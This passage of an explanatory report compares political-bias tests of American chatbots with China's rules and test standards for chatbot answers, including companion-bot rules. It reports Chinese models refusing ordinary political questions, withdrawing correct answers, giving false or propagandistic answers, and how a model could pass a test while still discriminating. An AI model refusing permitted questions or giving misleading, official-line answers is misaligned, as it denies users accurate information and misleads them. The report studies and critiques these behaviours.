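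Anthropic used its own product to grade its own product, which invites suspicion. It partly addressed this by having GPT-5 grade a sample too, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases. Human graders agreed with one another in 85%. However, high agreement between models shows that they apply a similar standard, and they could still share a bias. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so an agency could rerun the test with other graders or add new questions that no developer has trained for.

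The two companies' tests also detect different problems. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides would do well on Anthropic's pairs, but it might still favour one side when a user asks whether the country should admit more immigrants. OpenAI's neutral questions could reveal that. Both sets of scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use today, because the companies have since replaced the models they tested.

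### Grading one pair

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for a short essay arguing that the United States should admit more immigrants, then for one arguing that it should admit fewer. The chatbot writes both without objecting.

| | Essay for more immigration | Essay for less immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 words | 300 words |
| Arguments | Economic growth, labour shortages, family ties | Housing costs, low-paid workers' wages, pressure on schools |
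| Tone | Confident | Confident |
| Caveat | None | A closing note that most studies find little effect on average wages |

A program could check most of this table, but assessing the caveat takes judgement. One grader might mark the pair as uneven, because the user asked for two persuasive essays and the chatbot undercut only one. Another might pass it, because the caveat is accurate. A major review by the US National Academies in 2016 found that immigration had little long-run effect on overall wages, with losses mainly among earlier immigrants and people who had not finished high school. On this view, the chatbot corrected a claim that went beyond the evidence and would have done the same for the other side.

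The graders disagree about whether even-handedness means treating both essays alike or holding both to the same standard of evidence. The auditor can check whether the essay for more immigration also overstated something, such as the gain in growth, without a caveat. If it did, both graders should mark the pair down. If it didn't, they still have to choose between the two definitions. Adding a caveat to that essay just for symmetry would satisfy the grader who wants both treated alike, but it might mislead the reader about the strength of the evidence.

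Whoever chooses the pairs must similarly judge which questions are open, and governments have their own views on this. Hardly anyone would demand equally good essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control now describes the statement that they do not cause it as "not an evidence-based claim".

These choices can change a ranking. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on Anthropic's test amounts to about 68 of the 1,350 pairs, so a different rule on caveats might close or widen it. In 2026, Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a framework that separates a model's viewpoint preferences from its epistemic integrity, roughly its honesty in handling evidence. Reporting the two separately would let a regulator see that a chatbot leans left but treats evidence fairly, or that it is balanced only because it hedges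 everything. The regulator would still need a good way to measure each.

### Whether the order changed the models

Several companies were already working on political bias before the July 2025 order. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024. In April 2025, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left, and reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. xAI had already edited Grok's politics repeatedly. OpenAI reported a 30% improvement with GPT-5, but this is weak evidence that the order had an effect, because GPT-5 came out 15 days later, too soon for the order to have shaped most of its training.

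Results are also hard to compare across tests. Anthropic found that Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, several times Meta's figure. The companies had asked different questions, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the model had changed.

The order may have had more influence on what companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both released their evaluations within four months of it, when they had a commercial reason to show federal buyers that their models were neutral. Anthropic's evaluation may in turn have influenced M-26-04, which suggests using "prompt pairs" to test for political bias and appeared four weeks after Anthropic published a test of that kind.

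To attribute a change to the order, a researcher would first need the same test, with the same grader, on dated versions from before and after July 2025. They would also need a comparison group, because models might have moved anyway as users complained and methods improved. Suppose the average lean of models sold to the government fell from 12 points to 6, while that of models from companies with no federal business fell from 12 to 8. The estimated effect of the order would be the difference between the two changes:

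(6 − 12) − (8 − 12) = −2 points

So the order would account for two of the six points, but only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, because companies without federal contracts may hope to win some, and all of the companies face pressure from the same president. There are also only a handful of large developers, so one unusual model could produce the whole difference between the groups.

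A company could also satisfy the order without changing its public chatbot. M-26-04 lets agencies ask for tools to add their own instructions to a model's system prompt, so a vendor might supply a more neutral government edition. Testing both editions would show whether the government's purchasing power had also changed the public one.

The most direct evidence would be the companies' own records of what they changed, when, and why. Under M-26-04, an agency can ask a vendor which changes it made to satisfy foreign or state governments. The memo's list does not include changes made to satisfy the federal government, but an agency could ask about those in its next contract.

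## China's rules for chatbot answers

Chinese regulators set a score that chatbots must meet, decide which political answers are wrong, and require companies to correct a released model that gives those answers. American agencies can ask a vendor for evidence that its chatbot is politically neutral, but they have no required score to judge it by.

### The Interim Measures of 2023

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company or university develops but does not offer to the public there.

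Services must uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list has 12 of these, including democracy, equality, patriotism and harmony, but the Measures mostly list banned content. A chatbot may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The same clause also bans obscenity, ethnic hatred and harmful false information.

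Companies must also prevent discrimination based on race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health. This duty applies from choosing training data to running the service, and it covers more groups than New York's audits of hiring tools.

A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. The research institute CEIAS puts the total at 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025.

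A company that discovers illegal content in its chatbot's answers after release must stop generating and spreading it, remove it, and report it to the authorities. It must also correct the model through measures such as further training. Inspectors can make the company explain its training data, its algorithms and the rules its staff use to label data. Inspectors can also suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation.

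### Turning values into test scores

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns the duty to uphold "core socialist values" into questions and pass rates, because the phrase is too vague to test directly. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, whose chatbots come under the standard, helped draft it. It is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it to support the filing process, so companies have good reason to follow it. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

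The standard lists 31 risks, including eight that concern politics and public order and nine that concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The assessor prepares three banks of questions and draws random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
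|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% rule applies to the model's text before any filter changes it, so a company can't pass by putting a strict filter around a model that readily produces banned content.

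The third bank tests whether a model refuses too often. A model that refused every question would get perfect scores on the first two tests, because it would never produce banned content. To pass the third, it may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". But this test counts only refusals, so a chatbot can answer a question about Taiwan's history by reciting the government's position without being marked down for refusing or for producing banned content.

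A model can also pass despite failing every question about one kind of harm. The first bank needs only 50 questions on each kind of discrimination, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. Suppose a model gives a discriminatory answer to every question about sex, age, regional origin and health, but makes no other mistakes. If the sample has the same mix as the bank, the model fails 100 of 1,000 questions and passes with exactly 90%. It would still have to refuse the blatant requests in the second bank, but it could pass with subtler prejudice. Meta's settlement was similarly lenient about small groups.

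The test for discrimination also examines one answer at a time, so it can miss a model that rates a CV lower when the applicant is a woman but never writes a discriminatory sentence. A paired test, which compares the model's ratings of two CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender, would expose this bias, but the standard doesn't require one.

The standard also covers training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, a company must check a sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use the source. These categories include much more than political content, but the rule means that a model may never be trained on some material the authorities dislike.

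### Who checks after release

Companies do most of the checking themselves. They must monitor what users type, fix problems through further training, and repeat their safety assessment after every important update. They must also have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and the staff must follow changes in national policy and complaints from the public.

The standard also calls for the company to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updating it at least once a week and the question banks every month. A newly sensitive subject can therefore enter the keyword library within days, long before the company retrains the model.

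The CAC also checks models itself. Pan and Xu cite research by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, which found that special CAC teams had audited models, focusing heavily on politically sensitive questions. The CAC also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. It reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that two other companies had improved the software that blocks political and pornographic content. This is the regulator's own account, so it is better evidence of what companies had to do than of how well the changes worked.

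The public has a much smaller role. Users can complain to the authorities, and companies must describe the limitations of their services, but the standard does not require companies to publish their test questions or scores. The independent evidence comes from researchers who test the chatbots with their own questions.

### Refusals and errors on political questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using 145 questions about Chinese politics that they wrote in June 2023. For the questions, they drew on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Thirty questions covered less sensitive subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. They asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations, in both Chinese and English. Baidu's Ernie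 Bot received only the Chinese versions.

In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. CEIAS summarises the Chinese range as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.

Some answers were false or misleading, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer, to a question about internet censorship, left out the system that blocks foreign websites and praised the government for managing the internet according to law. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models in this part of the test. But the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range, so the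 evidence that Chinese models give false answers is weaker than the evidence that they refuse to answer. The automated accuracy check also agreed with human judges only 83% of the time.

These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese text online has been censored for decades, so a model trained on it may have less information about banned subjects. If that were the main cause, refusal rates should depend heavily on the language of the question. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between the two languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Weak technology is not a convincing explanation either, because the Chinese models refused the 30 less sensitive questions far less often.

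The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused much less than later Chinese models. This also suggests that regulation played a role, although ChatGLM's origins in academic research might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Even so, regulation is the most likely main cause, because the law requires this behaviour and the gap is largest on the subjects the law restricts. The exact rates are out of date, since the newest Chinese model in the study dates from early 2025, before the current standard took effect.

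### The model and the filters around it

Pan and Xu accessed the models through programming interfaces (APIs). People who use a chatbot's website are also subject to filters that the company has added. Two other studies help distinguish the effects of these filters from those of the model itself.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked five Chinese services 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times. They recorded both the data their computer received and the text shown on screen, so they could see whether a model had begun to answer before a filter blocked the answer.

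| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% |

All five services could block a question before the model answered it, or withdraw an answer the model had begun. Three of them could also stop after searching the web. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China is, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. The withdrawn answers from Qwen and DeepSeek were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the models had often written most of an answer before the service withdrew it.

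Services blocked questions very consistently but answers inconsistently. Of the 349 questions that had at least one answer blocked, only 29 had an answer blocked in all five attempts. This is probably because a model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain whatever triggers the filter. The study counted only visible blocking, so a low figure in the table does not mean that a service is open. For example, it did not count Doubao answers that avoided the subject or repeated the official line.

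The standard's 5% limit on refusals should discourage blocking a question as basic as who leads the country. But the limit appears among the requirements for models, so a refusal by a separate filter may not count towards it.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model itself, which anyone can download and run without the website's filters. The researchers first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An earlier collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects didn't do this well. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, and an OpenAI model also refused about 83% of them. The researchers kept only questions that three other models classified as safe.

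The researchers found about 10,030 English questions that the downloaded R1 would not answer properly. In 97% of these cases, it skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a stock answer praising China or its policies, rather than openly refusing. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". The researchers collected only questions that produced this behaviour, so the total does not show how common it is. But the answers do show that DeepSeek had trained some of the censorship into the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the behaviour persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's answers.

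### Retraining the downloadable models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that let others modify and republish it. A month later, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776. Its experts had listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese authorities censor. The company used the list to find 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained the model to answer them factually. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on censored subjects freely in a test of more than 1,000 examples, and that its mathematics and reasoning scores had hardly changed.

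Perplexity tested its own work, but outside researchers have partly confirmed the result. Can Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for forbidden subjects and found that the retraining had worked. But some of the party-line refusals came back when they ran a compressed copy of the same model. Retraining may have suppressed the old behaviour without fully erasing it, as sometimes happens with unlearning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes R1's censorship as a substantial but "partly editable" part of what the model learned.

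The CAC can inspect DeepSeek and have foreign chatbots blocked in China, but it cannot stop an American company from changing a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model and offering it to Americans. Similarly, if European or American regulators order a correction to a model, they cannot stop a company abroad from undoing it in a downloaded copy and offering that copy in its own country.

But few people who download a model will retrain it, so the original developer's choices can still spread widely. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek's models can inherit the censorship without their users knowing. Pan and Xu mention a similar concern about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that runs on Alibaba's Qwen. They also found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription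 praises Mao Zedong. A foreign travel company that built its service on the model might never learn why some customers got no answer.

Retraining also cannot easily supply what a model never learned. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses "censorship bias" to mean the effect of training on text that censors have already filtered. The effect may extend beyond Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* on Chinese state media in open training data, which Western developers may also use. The article stresses that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

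### Companion chatbots

China has since begun to regulate more than political content. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on addiction and psychological harm from humanlike chatbots, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called a significant expansion of the country's AI governance. The final rules came out on April 10, 2026, and took effect on July 15.

They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are outside their scope. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

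- Companies may not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships.
- Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.
- If a user appears to be in danger of suicide, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- The company must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

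Users must also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins links this duty to people who show signs of dependence, while *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes it as applying to everyone.

The ban on excessive catering to users is a direct rule against flattery, which California's law on companion chatbots lacks. But the rules set no measure of flattery comparable to the 90% pass rate for banned content, so inspectors and companies will have to decide case by case what is excessive. The assessments should at least give officials useful evidence, because they must cover users' ages and how long they use the service. Provincial offices of the CAC review the assessments in writing every year, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment.

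The rules also reduce users' privacy. A company has to analyse intimate conversations to detect despair or dependence, and it must know a user's age and emergency contact. Users can delete their chat histories, and the company needs separate consent to train on sensitive personal information in them. These safeguards give users some protection from the company, but less from a government that can demand its records.

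Companies began removing features before the rules took effect. Tencent removed a feature for creating custom characters from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July, as *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports, and users protested at losing their conversations. Doubao's official explanation was "product function adjustments", but given the timing and reports in Chinese state media, the rules were almost certainly the cause.

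The companies may have removed more than they had to. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), people also used these characters to learn languages and practise writing, and the rules exclude educational services. Closing the whole feature was probably easier than deciding which characters counted as companions. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, so people could still use chatbots for companionship.

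The fines are probably too small to have worried companies of this size. The maximum for a serious violation is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The power to shut down a service matters much more. The rules have been in force for less than five months, and nobody appears to have measured and published whether the remaining companion chatbots flatter users less or leave them less dependent.

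### Whether the control works, and whether it is legitimate

The Chinese government says the 2023 Measures are meant to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and to encourage the development of generative AI. To explain the companion rules, Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people.

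Some of these aims have support well beyond China. Many parents elsewhere would welcome a ban on virtual partners for children, and European law also requires companies to manage the risks their chatbots pose to public debate and elections. A defender of the Chinese rules could add that every country forbids some answers, and that a chatbot can spread a dangerous rumour to millions of people in a day.

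The human-rights objection is that the political rules go far beyond preventing such harm. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. International human rights law lets governments restrict that freedom to protect national security or public order, but only as far as necessary. Public order does not seem to require a chatbot to conceal who Liu Xiaobo was, and "harming the nation's image" could describe almost any accurate criticism of the government.

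The least informed users lose the most when a chatbot leaves out sensitive facts. Pan and Xu point out that someone who already understands Chinese politics may ask a sensitive question only to test the chatbot, while a less informed person asks because they want to know. Visitors to a blocked website can at least see that something is missing, but people who read a fluent answer can't tell from it that the main fact has been left out.

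China's rules are good evidence that a government can shape how chatbots answer, at least in the services it controls. The rules combine early intervention with repeated tests, and the government can close a service that does not comply. This success does not justify the values the government chose. A chatbot that complies is "aligned" only in the sense that it behaves as the officials who decide what is forbidden want it to. Chinese citizens cannot vote those officials out or challenge them through independent courts or a free press.

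The method does not depend on those values. A regulator in a democracy could use the same three kinds of question bank, and the same limit on needless refusals, to test for dangerous medical advice. It could also publish old questions as it replaced them, so people could object to what it chose to test.
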